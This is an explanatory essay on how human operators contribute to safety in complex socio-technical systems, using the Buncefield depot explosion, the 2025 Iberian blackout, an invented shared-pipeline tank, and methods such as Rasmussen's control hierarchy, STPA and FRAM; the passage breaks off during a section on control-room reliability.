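# Human operators in the safety management of complex socio-technical systems

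## What operators contribute to safety

A socio-technical system is a set of equipment, people, organisations and rules that together produce a result none of them could produce alone. An electricity grid is one, and so are a refinery, a nuclear power station, a fuel depot and the air traffic control of a continent. Each of them employs operators, the people who monitor and control a hazardous process in real time: control-room staff, pilots, grid dispatchers. (The firm that runs the installation is the operating company, which is a different thing.)

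*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) divides these systems into three layers. Governance, which includes regulation, is at the top, the management of individual systems is in the middle, and tasks and technology are at the bottom, where operators work. People in the higher layers decide most of what an operator can see and do, often years in advance.

Much of the daily work of keeping such a system safe is local. A local control is a device, rule or action that keeps one part of the system within its limits, such as a thermostat, a speed limit, or an operator slowing a pump. A safeguard, also called a barrier or layer of protection, is a device or action meant to stop an accident sequence. System-level safety is the absence of serious harm from the system as a whole. Good local controls do not guarantee it, because it also depends on how the parts interact.

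### A petrol tank on a shared pipeline

A hypothetical depot has one petrol tank, supplied from a refinery by a pipeline that also serves several other depots. The pumps belong to a pipeline company whose control room is far away. A gauge measures the level in the tank and shows it on the depot operator's screen, and the operator must close the inlet valve when the tank reaches its planned level. If the gauge reading rises past a higher set point, a high-level alarm sounds and the operator must stop the flow at once. If the level rises further still, an automatic trip, a switch with its own sensor, shuts off the flow.

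Suppose the alarm sounds and the operator closes the valve, making this tank safe. The pumps are still running, so pressure in the line rises and petrol meant for this tank flows to the other depots, whose tanks fill faster than their operators planned. If no depot has room, the refinery has to hold back its product. The operator was right to close the valve, but doing so created a problem for people at the other depots and the refinery, who may not know it is coming.

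*WG1 Proposals*, drafted by a working group of the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG) for the 2009 British fuel storage standards, recommends that the receiving site have final control over filling and be able to stop a transfer without relying on a distant third party or a working telephone line. Under the same recommendation, sites should also consider how stopping a transfer would affect the pipeline network, the other facilities on it and the refineries.

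A real overflow lies behind those proposals. Early on 11 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, spilled petrol until the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days. *Buncefield*, the account by the regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes equipment much like that of the invented tank. The gauge stuck at 03:05, and none of its three alarms sounded because they all depended on its reading. The independent switch could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at 05:37. The operators in this case were the control-room supervisors. For two of the three pipelines that fed the depot, they could not see whether the line was running or how fast. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the line filling Tank 912 rose from 550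 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

### Defence in depth

Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. In IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency on nuclear safety restates the principle as several consecutive, independent levels of protection that must all fail before anyone is harmed. Nuclear engineers usually count five levels, as in IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), from preventing abnormal operation to limiting harm off site after a release. The advisory group's first stated aim for defence in depth is to compensate for human and component failures. In that aim, people are a source of failure, although operators also provide some of the protection.

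The most important word in that definition is "independent". The invented tank appears to have three defences: gauge, alarm and trip. But the alarm takes its reading from the gauge, so if the gauge sticks, the alarm does not sound and the operator does not know to respond. The trip is the only defence against that fault. Dependence means that the failure of one safeguard makes the failure of another more likely. After Buncefield, HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2007) asked depots to show that their filling controls had "sufficient independence to ensure timely and safe shutdown".

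Safeguards can depend on each other through more than their wiring. At Buncefield, one contractor both maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and its staff thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device. The COMAH Competent Authority adds that the failings of each device increased reliance on the other, and that management never examined the two together. The IAEA advisers list the control room among the things that several small reactors on one site might share, and through which one cause could disable more than one reactor.

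### When every part works

Even perfect independence would not prevent every accident, because some accidents don't start with something breaking. Nancy Leveson, in *Safety-III*, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses and treats reliability as a separate property. Her example is a gun, which is equally reliable when fired in an empty desert or a crowded shopping mall, but is unsafe only in the mall. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents can come from components that have not failed but interact in unsafe ways. In the invented depots, for example, every valve closes when it should and every alarm sounds, but the last depot on the line still has more petrol arriving than it can take.

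The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows the same thing on a far larger scale, though less clearly. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, dispatchers in Spain and France damped power swings across the network in the half hour before the collapse by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. The swings died down, but the voltage in Iberia rose. Generators then began to disconnect, because their protection takes them off the grid when voltage gets too high. That is a sensible control for an individual plant, but these plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that props up voltage, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. The grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds.

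Automatic defence plans in both countries activated but could not stop the collapse. They were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which shows up as falling frequency, and this was a voltage problem. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, also found that many protection settings diverged from the rules or from what the system needed, and that some generators gave less voltage support than the rules required. Still, the grid collapsed even though the defence plans and the damping measures both worked as designed.

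It also limits what anyone can ask of operators. The Spanish dispatchers had more equipment for lowering the voltage, but they had to switch it by hand and had no time to do so. Designers can sometimes provide that time. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers deliberately loosened the links between its parts. They divided the airspace into sectors with tightly controlled handovers and spaced aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters.

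### Where operators enter safety management

Operators take part in every step of safety management: finding out what could go wrong, deciding how much it matters, taking measures against it, checking that those measures still work, and learning from what happens.

| Step | On the invented tank | What operators bring |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | List the ways petrol could escape, including those that start elsewhere on the pipeline | Knowledge of how filling really goes, such as sudden changes in flow |
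| Assessing risk | Judge how likely an overflow is and how bad it would be | A realistic view of whether someone busy would hear the alarm and act in time |
| Controlling risk | Install the gauge, alarm and trip, and write the filling procedure | The planned stop, and the response if the alarm sounds |
| Monitoring | Check that the safeguards still work | Reports of a sticking gauge or an alarm that sounds for nothing |
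| Learning | Change equipment and rules after faults and near misses | An account of the shift, including whatever they did to cope |

The items in the right-hand column are easily lost. At Buncefield, the people on shift knew a good deal about the state of their safeguards, but very little of it reached anyone who could act on it. Nobody had ever carried out a risk assessment of control-room operations. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in the three months or so before the explosion, and supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. The COMAH Competent Authority found none of this in the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Shift handovers were unpaid and lasted about 15 minutes, and the handover form was designed for only one of the three pipelines. One supervisor did ask for a back-up switch because the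 gauge was becoming unreliable.

Outside audits of the site's management systems did not prevent any of this. Laroche, Bieder and Villena-López offer a general explanation in *Managing Future Challenges for Safety* (2022). Hazardous industries have adopted formal safety management systems since the 1990s. These systems have to be auditable, so they favour what a company can demonstrate, namely anticipated situations, written responses and clear accountabilities. Better-run companies also have a second set of practices, in which people adapt to what nobody anticipated. An audit of the formal system can miss this adapting completely, whether it is keeping the workplace safe or covering up a fault.

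### Four contributions

Operators contribute to safety in four ways, and a job description that covers only one does not ensure that they contribute in the other three.

Procedures describe one of the operator's contributions, which is carrying out planned safeguards. The alarm on the hypothetical tank protects nothing until an operator closes a valve, so the operator is as much a part of that safeguard as the siren. To do this, the operator needs an accurate signal and a means of acting on it. Buncefield's supervisors relied on the alarms to control filling, but the stuck gauge kept the alarms from sounding. Their screens also showed a red emergency stop button that had never been connected, and some of them did not know this. Given these faults, it would be odd to blame the supervisors for the safeguard's failure.

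Operators and others on site also notice things that sensors miss, which helps most when they know what their response will do. At Buncefield, members of the public and tanker drivers waiting to load spotted the vapour cloud. According to the accident map by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), a driver smelled petrol and pressed the fire alarm. Only people detected the release that night, and they did so late. The alarm went off at 06:01, 24 minutes after the tank began to overflow, and started the firewater pump, which probably supplied the spark for the explosion. Whoever raised the alarm was following the site's own arrangements.

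Every operator also has to balance production against safety. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* describes operators as both producers and defenders against failure, and notes that outsiders rarely acknowledge both roles. The supervisors at Buncefield understood that two of the pipelines had priority, because slowing them might incur a financial penalty for the site. When storage was short, they sometimes let tanks fill past the "high" alarm, and less often past the "high-high" one. No procedure told them when that was acceptable. Many such choices, each reasonable at the time, can move a site towards its safety boundary, the limit of operating conditions beyond which control may be lost. PSLG wants operators to halt a transfer even when something only seems wrong, and accepts that this means many more false alarms. On a shared pipeline, some of those false alarms also disrupt neighbouring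 depots.

Operators also improvise when plans run out, which people admire but seldom document. Supervisors at Buncefield used a small alarm clock to gain some protection against overfilling, because they trusted neither the gauges nor the switches. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, they worked out from the free space and the filling rate when a tank should be nearly full, and set the timer accordingly. The fix was ingenious but fragile, because a timer set for 550 cubic metres an hour rings too late if the tank fills at 900. It also helped the depot keep running with a gauge that needed a proper repair. The restoration after the Iberian blackout may be a more successful example. Attempts to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, and dispatchers restored them with supply from neighbouring zones, Power Magazine reports. Re-energising from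 a neighbour is a standard method, though, so it is hard to tell how much of this was improvised and how much was a backup plan.

### Liability or resource

The literature contains two views of operators. One treats them as the unreliable component, because they forget, misread and take short cuts, so a safe design leaves them as little to do as possible. The other holds that operators keep the system safe by adjusting to conditions its designers never foresaw. A passage by the psychologist James Reason about major accidents can be used to support both views. He wrote that human failures played the dominant part in all the accidents he reviewed, and that even where equipment was faulty, investigators later judged that the right human action could have prevented the outcome or made it less severe.

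Judgements made after an accident that an operator acted wrongly deserve some suspicion. Cook regards hindsight as the main obstacle to investigating accidents, because the right action looks obvious once the outcome is known. Failures are also recorded far better than rescues. Buncefield was investigated for four years, but nobody investigates the nights when a supervisor glanced at a screen, felt uneasy and moved the petrol to another tank. The view that operators are a source of error is therefore easier to document, but that doesn't make it right.

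Erik Hollnagel contrasted seeing people as a hazard with seeing them as a resource, and attached the second view to an approach called Safety-II. Leveson rejects that choice, arguing that safety engineers never worked from the first view. They have long kept people in systems that they could have automated, because people can do things that automation cannot. She thinks the design has to allow operators to be flexible and handle the unexpected. By that standard, the first question about the supervisors at Buncefield is why they had an alarm clock but no flow meter.

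## Mapping how local controls add up to system safety

An equipment check at Buncefield would not have found the missing flow readings, because broken equipment was not the cause. To find a gap like that before an accident, someone has to map who controls what, what information each of them has, and which of their actions affect others.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led him to study successively higher levels, first the operators, then the people who plan operators' work, and finally managers and legislators. By 1997, when he published *Risk management in a dynamic society*, he had concluded that safety is a control problem at every level, and that nobody can understand it by studying each level separately and adding up the results.

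### From government to the hazardous process

Rasmussen's diagram has the hazardous process at the bottom and six levels above it: work, staff, management, company, regulators and industry associations, and government. Laws pass down the levels and become regulations, then company policy, then plans, and finally actions such as turning a valve. Information passes up, from readings and work logs through incident reports to public opinion. Rasmussen wrote "judgment" between the levels because a rule is always more general than the situation it has to fit.

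The recommendation that a depot should be able to stop a transfer by itself depends on decisions at three levels. The operating company decides which valve will stop the transfer, a manager decides who may close it, and an operator on the night shift decides whether an unusual reading justifies closing it.

The levels also change at different speeds. Rasmussen estimated that regulators need six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules, and saw this as one reason American law had turned to general duties and left the details to companies. That moves judgement closer to the people who know the plant, but it works only if they also understand its hazards and what they learn reaches the levels above. *Designing System Reforms*, a paper on turning incident analyses into prevention, uses the term "vertical integration" for a system in which decisions at the top affect practice at the bottom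 and are shaped by information from there. Buncefield lacked this integration, as the unlogged faults of its gauge showed.

### Drawing the structure for the tank

A control structure is a diagram of boxes and arrows. The analyst starts with the physical process, adds every person and device that can change it, and draws an arrow down for each action and an arrow up for each piece of information. For every controller, Rasmussen asks what its production and safety objectives are, what information it gets about the actual state of the process, whether it can compare that information with the objectives, and whether it is capable of acting, which includes knowing how the system will respond. For human controllers, he also asks whether they are committed to safety, meaning whether they give it enough priority and whether anything in the flow of work prompts them to think of it.

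For the invented tank, the answers look like this:

| Controller | Objective | Information | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip | Stop the flow at the highest permitted level | Its own level sensor | Shuts off the inlet |
| Depot operator | Fill the tank to the planned level without a spill | Gauge and alarm | Inlet valve |
| Operators at the other depots | The same, for their own tanks | Their own gauges and alarms | Their own valves |
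| Pipeline control room | Deliver the scheduled volumes | Pump speed and line pressure | Pumps |
| Refinery planner | Keep product moving out | Stocks and the delivery schedule | Production rate and schedule |

Every row is reasonable, but the third column shows that nobody has a figure for the free space in all the tanks combined, which determines whether closing one valve is safe for the rest of the line.

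Suppose the pipeline carries 900 cubic metres an hour, split equally between three depots, so each tank fills at 300 cubic metres an hour. The third depot has 225 cubic metres of room left, and its operator expects to close the valve in 45 minutes. Now the first depot closes its valve because of an alarm. If the pumps keep up the same total flow, the two remaining depots receive 450 cubic metres an hour each, and the third tank reaches its planned level in 30 minutes. The third operator has 15 minutes less than expected to close the valve and cannot tell why from the available readings.

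An analyst can use the same drawing to find the points that depend on human judgement alone. For each action in the last column, the analyst asks what else it changes and looks for a device or rule that alerts someone who can respond to the change. When the trip closes the inlet, the gauge shows the level steadying, so that link exists. When the operator closes the valve, no arrow runs from the operator to the other depots or the pump controls. The only connection is the operator, who must think of the other depots during an alarm and telephone them. A designer who finds such a point can either build the missing link, such as a signal from the valve to the pumps, or continue to rely on the operator and make sure that person has the necessary information, time and authority.

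### Drift towards the boundary

A map like this describes the system on the day someone draws it, but Rasmussen's best-known argument is that the system then moves. He pictured work as taking place in a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Within this space, people are free to choose how they do the job, and they experiment in small random steps, which he compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Management steadily pushes work away from economic failure, towards lower cost, while staff steadily drift away from overwork, towards less effort. Both pressures tend to push work towards the safety boundary.

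Defence in depth makes the movement hard to notice, because a lapse in one safeguard has no visible effect while the others hold. For example, the depot might stop testing the trip on its tank because the operator always stops the flow in time, while the operator, knowing there is a trip, has started waiting for the alarm before closing the valve. Each habit is fairly safe as long as the other safeguard is sound, but neither party knows about the other's habit. Rasmussen argued that the safety boundary for one person depends on which safeguards other people have already let lapse. He expected safeguards to degenerate systematically wherever cost pressure dominates.

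*Going Solid*, a paper on patient safety, adds a second line, a little inside the real boundary, that people treat as the edge of acceptable practice. When they notice they have crossed this line, they hurry back and often call the episode a near miss. They can also cross it unintentionally when they are unsure where they are in relation to it. The "high" alarm at Buncefield was arguably such a line, but it had stopped working as one because supervisors sometimes filled tanks past it when storage was short.

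The evidence for drift comes from accident cases and simulation. Rasmussen relied on court reports from Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, which he read as showing organisations that had moved towards an accident under cost pressure, rather than a coincidence of independent failures. Companies that were under the same pressure but never had an accident don't appear in such reports, so these cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. In 2021 researchers turned Rasmussen's diagram into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation of quantities that feed back on each other. In a variety of scenarios, pressure to improve performance made the simulated organisation drift until it was running at a very high risk of catastrophic failure. The pressures Rasmussen named are therefore enough to produce the behaviour he described, but the modellers put those pressures in, so the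 simulation can't establish that they are what moved any real company. The original diagram also has no units, so a depot manager cannot use it to measure how far a site is from the edge.

Rasmussen was sceptical of the usual remedies, such as wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to adapt to a wider margin until they have used it up, and campaigns work only while someone keeps pushing them. He put more hope in making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it and letting them practise there.

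### Zeebrugge

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. In his diagram of the accident, Rasmussen traces it to decisions in six areas: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, traffic scheduling and the running of the ship. He lists things that made the ship less stable, including equipment the shipyard had added, trucks that routinely carried excess loads, and too many passengers. He also shows that the crew docked differently because managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and were pressing to save time.

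People in each of these areas were trying to run their own part efficiently, and none of them could judge the state of the ship's defences because it depended on the other departments' decisions. One person's ordinary slip could then trigger the accident. Rasmussen thought that if an extra precaution had prevented that slip, another would probably have triggered the accident at another time.

He also noted on the diagram that an accident analyst can easily lay out the combination, while the people making daily decisions will very likely not see how those decisions combine. This is true but a little unfair to them, because the analyst already knows which ship sank. Before the accident, the choice of berth was one of hundreds of decisions with no obvious connection to stability. A method meant to help at that stage has to work without information about the outcome.

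### STPA, step by step

Nancy Leveson designed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method based on her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents happen when the parts of a system, and the interactions between them, are not kept within safe constraints. Analysts use STPA to look for unsafe control, which can occur even when nothing has failed, whereas a fault tree traces an accident back through combinations of failures.

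The analyst begins with the losses that matter. For the tank and its pipeline, these could be death or injury, petrol in the ground or water, and a fuel shortage in the region.

The next step is to identify hazards. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports Leveson's narrow definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. At the depot, "the level in any tank on the line is above its safe maximum" and "more petrol is on its way than the open tanks have room for" are both hazards. A spark is not, because the depot cannot control every spark. An analyst who looked at only one tank would write down the first hazard and miss the second. Each hazard is then restated as a constraint, so the second becomes "petrol on its way must never exceed the room available".

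The third step is to draw the control structure, as above. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways: the controller does not give the action when it is needed for safety, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Here are two of the depot operator's actions, closing the inlet valve and telling the pipeline control room about it.

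| Kind of unsafe action | Closing the inlet valve | Telling the pipeline control room |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The tank reaches its limit and the valve stays open | The valve is shut and nobody calls, so the pumps run on |
| Given when it does harm | The valve shuts while the other depots are nearly full and the pumps are running | The operator asks for the flow to go to a depot that has no room |
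| Wrong time | The operator closes the valve after petrol has reached the top | The call comes when the last depot is already overfull |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The operator releases the control before the valve is fully shut | The operator hangs up before the control room confirms |

The most useful finding, in the second row, is that closing the valve can be necessary for this tank and harmful for the line at the same moment. The analysis of the depot operator's job therefore leads to a requirement for another company. The pipeline company's control room must slow its pumps within a set time of any depot closing its valve, whether or not anyone calls. Telling the operator to check with the other depots first would be wrong, because the tank could overflow during the call.

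In the last step the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a competent controller might act unsafely, or why a correct action might have no effect. Buncefield's unconnected emergency stop button is a clear example of the second kind. The first kind often depends on what Leveson calls the process model, the controller's picture of the state of the process and how it behaves. Dobbe lists a process model as one of four conditions for control, alongside a goal, a way to act and a way to observe, and cites Leveson's view that accidents often happen when the model does not match the process.

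An operator's process model consists of beliefs, which can be wrong even when the operator is careful. If the gauge sticks at 80 per cent, the depot operator believes the tank has room and leaves the valve open. The operator at the third depot believes that petrol is arriving at 300 cubic metres an hour, which was true until someone 40 kilometres away closed a valve. Both act correctly on what they know. For each such belief, the analyst asks what would have corrected it and so identifies specific equipment, such as a second level sensor or a flow meter with an alarm for sudden changes in flow.

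### Hazards that nobody listed

One objection to this approach is that nobody can list every hazard at the design stage. Much of the support for this objection comes from Rasmussen, who argues that people who write instructions cannot foresee all the local circumstances, so workers practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear plants. If an analysis describes a job that nobody does, its scenarios will not apply to the real system. This is the reason to study the work itself, and one tool for doing so is Hollnagel's FRAM, a method of mapping how everyday tasks vary and affect each other.

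Supporters of Leveson's approach reply that STPA needs only a list of the states the system must never be in, which is much shorter and changes less than a list of everything that could go wrong. Dozens of unforeseen events could leave too much petrol in the line, and the constraint on the pumps deals with all of them. The analysis also continues after the plant opens. Dobbe presents hazard analysis as feeding operation and oversight as well as design, and Rasmussen wanted the assumptions behind a risk analysis written down as a specification that people can check against data once the plant is running.

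This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to realise that closing one valve makes another tank fill faster, and a large system has far more interactions than three depots on a pipe. A blackout that its investigators called the first of its kind in Europe is a fair test of how much anyone could have mapped in advance.

### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Grid voltage rises when lines and plants produce more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. In Spain, several groups each controlled part of that balance.

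Dispatchers at Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission grid, could connect lines, change transformer settings and switch shunt reactors (coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power), all by hand. Conventional power stations (gas, coal, nuclear and large hydro) were required to adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage steady. Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Plant owners chose the protection settings that determined when their plants would disconnect from the grid.

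EPRI, the American electric power research institute, notes that fewer large generators with voltage control were online that morning than on any other day in recent years. One unit in Andalusia had dropped out the evening before. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's factual findings, another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, Red Eléctrica assessed the grid's security and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

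Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes the control room's actions almost minute by minute. At 12:03 power began to swing about 0.6 times a second, and the voltage swung with it, falling to 375 kilovolts in places on a nominally 400-kilovolt grid. Following an agreed protocol, the dispatchers connected more lines, cut exports to France by 800 megawatts and set the direct-current link to France to constant power. They also disconnected shunt reactors because voltage was low. When the swing returned at 12:16, they disconnected more reactors. At 12:19 a slower swing appeared, of a kind familiar across the European grid, and they connected more lines and reduced exports to France and Portugal.

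Each of these steps made sense as a response to swings and low voltage, but most of them also left the grid prone to high voltage. A long line produces reactive power whenever it is energised, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current it carries. If the current halves, the absorption drops to a quarter, while the production hardly changes. So connecting lines and cutting exports both tended to raise the voltage, and the disconnected reactors could no longer hold it down. From 12:22, as the swings died away, voltage rose across the country and the dispatchers started reconnecting reactors. By 12:32 they had about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity connected, according to ENTSO-E's expert panel.

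Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Because their power factor was fixed, they also absorbed less reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output, so the grid lost roughly 100 megavars of absorption as voltage was rising. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting plants that had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Further disconnections followed 19 seconds later.

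The voltage on the transmission side at Granada was 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435. The protection acted on a voltage measured on the plant's side of the transformer, which the dispatchers' usual checks don't cover. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer was still on a setting chosen for the earlier low voltage, and calls the disconnection incorrect. Even perfect settings would have left little margin. Power Magazine reports that the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so plants could be allowed to disconnect when the grid was running at its permitted maximum.

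Dispatchers lacked the information that Rasmussen's question concerns. According to pv magazine, the panel found that they could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying. Several large conventional generators were delivering their reference value less than 75 per cent of the time. The rules did not specify how fast they had to respond and attached no financial consequence to falling short. In Leveson's terms, the control room had planned the day using a process model in which these plants would hold the voltage, and it had no measurement to correct that model.

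The official alarm thresholds did not help either. According to a chapter of the final report, reproduced on the blog *Licencia Creative Commons* (2026), none of the swings before the blackout met any of the criteria of the European incident scale. The high voltage in Spain also did not meet them, because it stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

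Red Eléctrica, which has an obvious interest in whether the blackout could have been foreseen, states that at noon there were no signs of what followed. In the same document, it reports that voltage at some substations had jumped by about 30 kilovolts shortly after 11:00, and that railway transformers at two of them had tripped while the transmission voltage was in range. It calls this a possible prelude to the later events. Power Magazine adds that the panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. Albustami and Taha built a tool that calculates the voltage at each plant's protection and predicts which plants would trip next. On a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, it flagged the event that starts the cascade. However, they designed it after the blackout, knowing what to look for, and it depends on relay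 data that grid companies often lack. Voltage high enough to make generators disconnect belongs on any grid's list of hazards, but people had not mapped how many separate, permitted actions led to it.

The panel recommends replacing some of the dispatchers' judgement with automatic controls, such as reactors that switch without a dispatcher and renewable plants that respond to voltage. The dispatchers did think about the whole system. By Red Eléctrica's account, they recognised after the second round of swings that their own measures had left them less flexibility to control voltage, and they asked for another gas-fired plant in the south to help. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, but the grid collapsed about ten minutes after the request.

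## Finding out what operators do in practice

A control diagram of the Spanish grid would show that dispatchers can request gas-fired plants, but not why they requested one shortly before the collapse. To learn such reasons, someone has to watch operators work or ask them afterwards.

Work as imagined is the job as procedures and designers describe it, and it nearly always differs from work as done, which is the job as people carry it out. Workers in an industrial dispute exploit the difference when they "work to rule", following the procedures exactly and so getting less done. Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, point out that companies seem to leave the procedures unchanged after such a dispute and to go on praising departures from them. Workers can be as badly informed as managers. They often don't know how the designers expected the job to go, so they can depart from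 the design while believing they are doing everything correctly.

### Watching and asking

The most direct method is to sit in the control room and take notes, including when managers are away. *Dependable Red Hot Action*, a study of operators at a steel plant's roughing mill, covered all three daily shifts and people with different levels of skill. Tank 912 at Buncefield overflowed before dawn on a Sunday, and an observer who worked only office hours would have learned little about how the depot ran at that time.

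Observation is good for finding interruptions, short cuts and private aids such as Buncefield's alarm clock. However, it is likely to miss rare events, and people may behave better when watched. Observers also see only the present. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, researchers who studied unusually safe organisations did not know their histories, and so probably missed practices that had outlived their purpose.

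Task analysis is more systematic. The analyst starts from a goal, such as filling the tank to its planned level, and breaks it into steps: check the free space, open the valve, watch the gauge, close the valve, confirm that the flow has stopped. For each step, the analyst records the operator's cue to act, the action, and the evidence that it worked. On the invented tank, this exposes a weakness in the last step, because the operator confirms that the flow has stopped by seeing the gauge hold steady, and a stuck gauge also holds steady. Task analysis tends to miss whatever else the operator is doing at the time, and an analyst who takes the steps from the manual will only reproduce work as imagined.

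Neither method gets far into an operator's reasoning. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, who were studying fire commanders, developed an interview to explore it, called the critical decision method. The interviewer picks one difficult incident that the person handled and goes through it several times, first to hear the story and then to establish the timeline and the points where the person made a decision. Next, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, expected and considered at each point. Finally, they ask what would have happened if something had been different or if a beginner had been in charge. Such interviews can uncover cues that no manual mentions, such as the sound of a pump. But they depend on memory, and people who know how the incident ended may remember being more certain than they were.

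Recorded data can make up for some of this. For *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) interviewed pilots and tower controllers and also analysed recordings from aircraft. In one recording, the crew reset the selected speed early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. The recorder captured the new setting but not the reason for it, and the researchers concluded that they needed people's own accounts to explain the data.

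### Near misses and weak signals

A near miss is an unplanned event that could have caused harm but did not. A weak signal is ambiguous information whose bearing on safety is not yet clear, such as a gauge sticking briefly. Ale and Slater argue that any gap between planned and actual work is a signal of this kind, strong if harm follows and weaker each time it does not. As work drifts towards the safety boundary, each uneventful night therefore makes the evidence of drift look less important.

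Reporting schemes cover every shift for years, which no observer can do. But people report only what strikes them as odd, and admitting a mistake is embarrassing. Safety specialists therefore recommend a "just culture", in which the company does not punish people for honest errors. Ale and Slater support this but warn that if the company rewards reports, people may invent near misses, making the count worthless. They add that a culture without blame can also protect the managers whose decisions caused the problem.

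Operators rarely report successful recoveries to these schemes. The pilots and controllers whom Holbrook and colleagues interviewed saw handling routine disturbances as part of the job, and so not worth reporting.

Even honest reports are hard to interpret without a denominator, the number of times the event could have happened. Fourteen sticking episodes in three months is a much higher rate if the depot filled the tank 20 times than if it filled it 200 times. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System* (Prinzel, Krois and colleagues, 2024) cites reports of at least 46 near misses in July 2023, some between airliners, as a reason not to judge safety by the absence of accidents. That is fair, but reports can increase because flying has become more dangerous or because people have become more willing to report.

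### FRAM on the invented tank

Analysts can put such findings together using Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). They list the functions that make up the work, meaning the things people and equipment do, and describe each under six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | For "close the inlet valve" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The gauge reading nears the planned level |
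| Output | What the function produces | The flow into this tank stops |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | Someone who knows the tank is filling is at the screen |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Power for the valve, and the operator's attention |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The filling procedure |
| Time | When it must happen, and how long it may take | The minutes left before the tank reaches its planned level |

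The analyst then links the functions, because the output of one is often an aspect of another. "Hand over the shift" produces the precondition in the table. "Close the inlet valve" at another depot changes the time available at this one. Finally, the analyst estimates how much each output varies on ordinary days and looks for variations that could combine.

The third depot on the pipeline has room for 225 cubic metres and receives 300 an hour, so its operator has 45 minutes before the tank reaches its planned level. An observer might notice that operators there hand over the shift while the tank is filling, which usually keeps them from the screen for 25 minutes and sometimes for 35. A slow handover alone is harmless, because only 175 cubic metres arrive in 35 minutes. If the first depot closes its valve just as the handover starts, the flow rises to 450 cubic metres an hour, but only about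 188 arrive during a normal handover. If the valve closes at the start of a slow handover, about 263 cubic metres arrive, and the tank passes its planned level before anyone looks at the screen.

Nothing has broken, so a list of component failures would not include this case. The high-level alarm would probably bring the operator back in time, but the depot would then be relying on a safeguard to do what the plan was meant to do. Hollnagel calls this kind of combination functional resonance. FRAM alone does not show how likely it is. The analysis also requires someone to have found out about the handovers, so it depends on findings from the other methods.

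### Four ways of running a control room

From the 1980s, a group of researchers studied aircraft carriers, nuclear power stations and air traffic control centres to find out how organisations doing such dangerous work had so few disasters. *The Resilient Organization* (Boin and van Eeten, 2013) summarises what these "high-reliability organisations" had in common. Their staff were technically very competent and knew exactly which events must never happen. They had elaborate procedures and a culture of caution, but in an emergency the formal hierarchy could give way to small teams solving problems together.

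Emery Roe and Paul Schulman extended this research to the control rooms of grids and other networks. A nuclear station can keep its surroundings stable with fences, guards and a steady output, but a grid cannot, because weather, demand and breakdowns keep changing the conditions it faces. In *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability crisis management*, Schulman and Roe (2011) argue that operators keep such a service steady by varying what they do.

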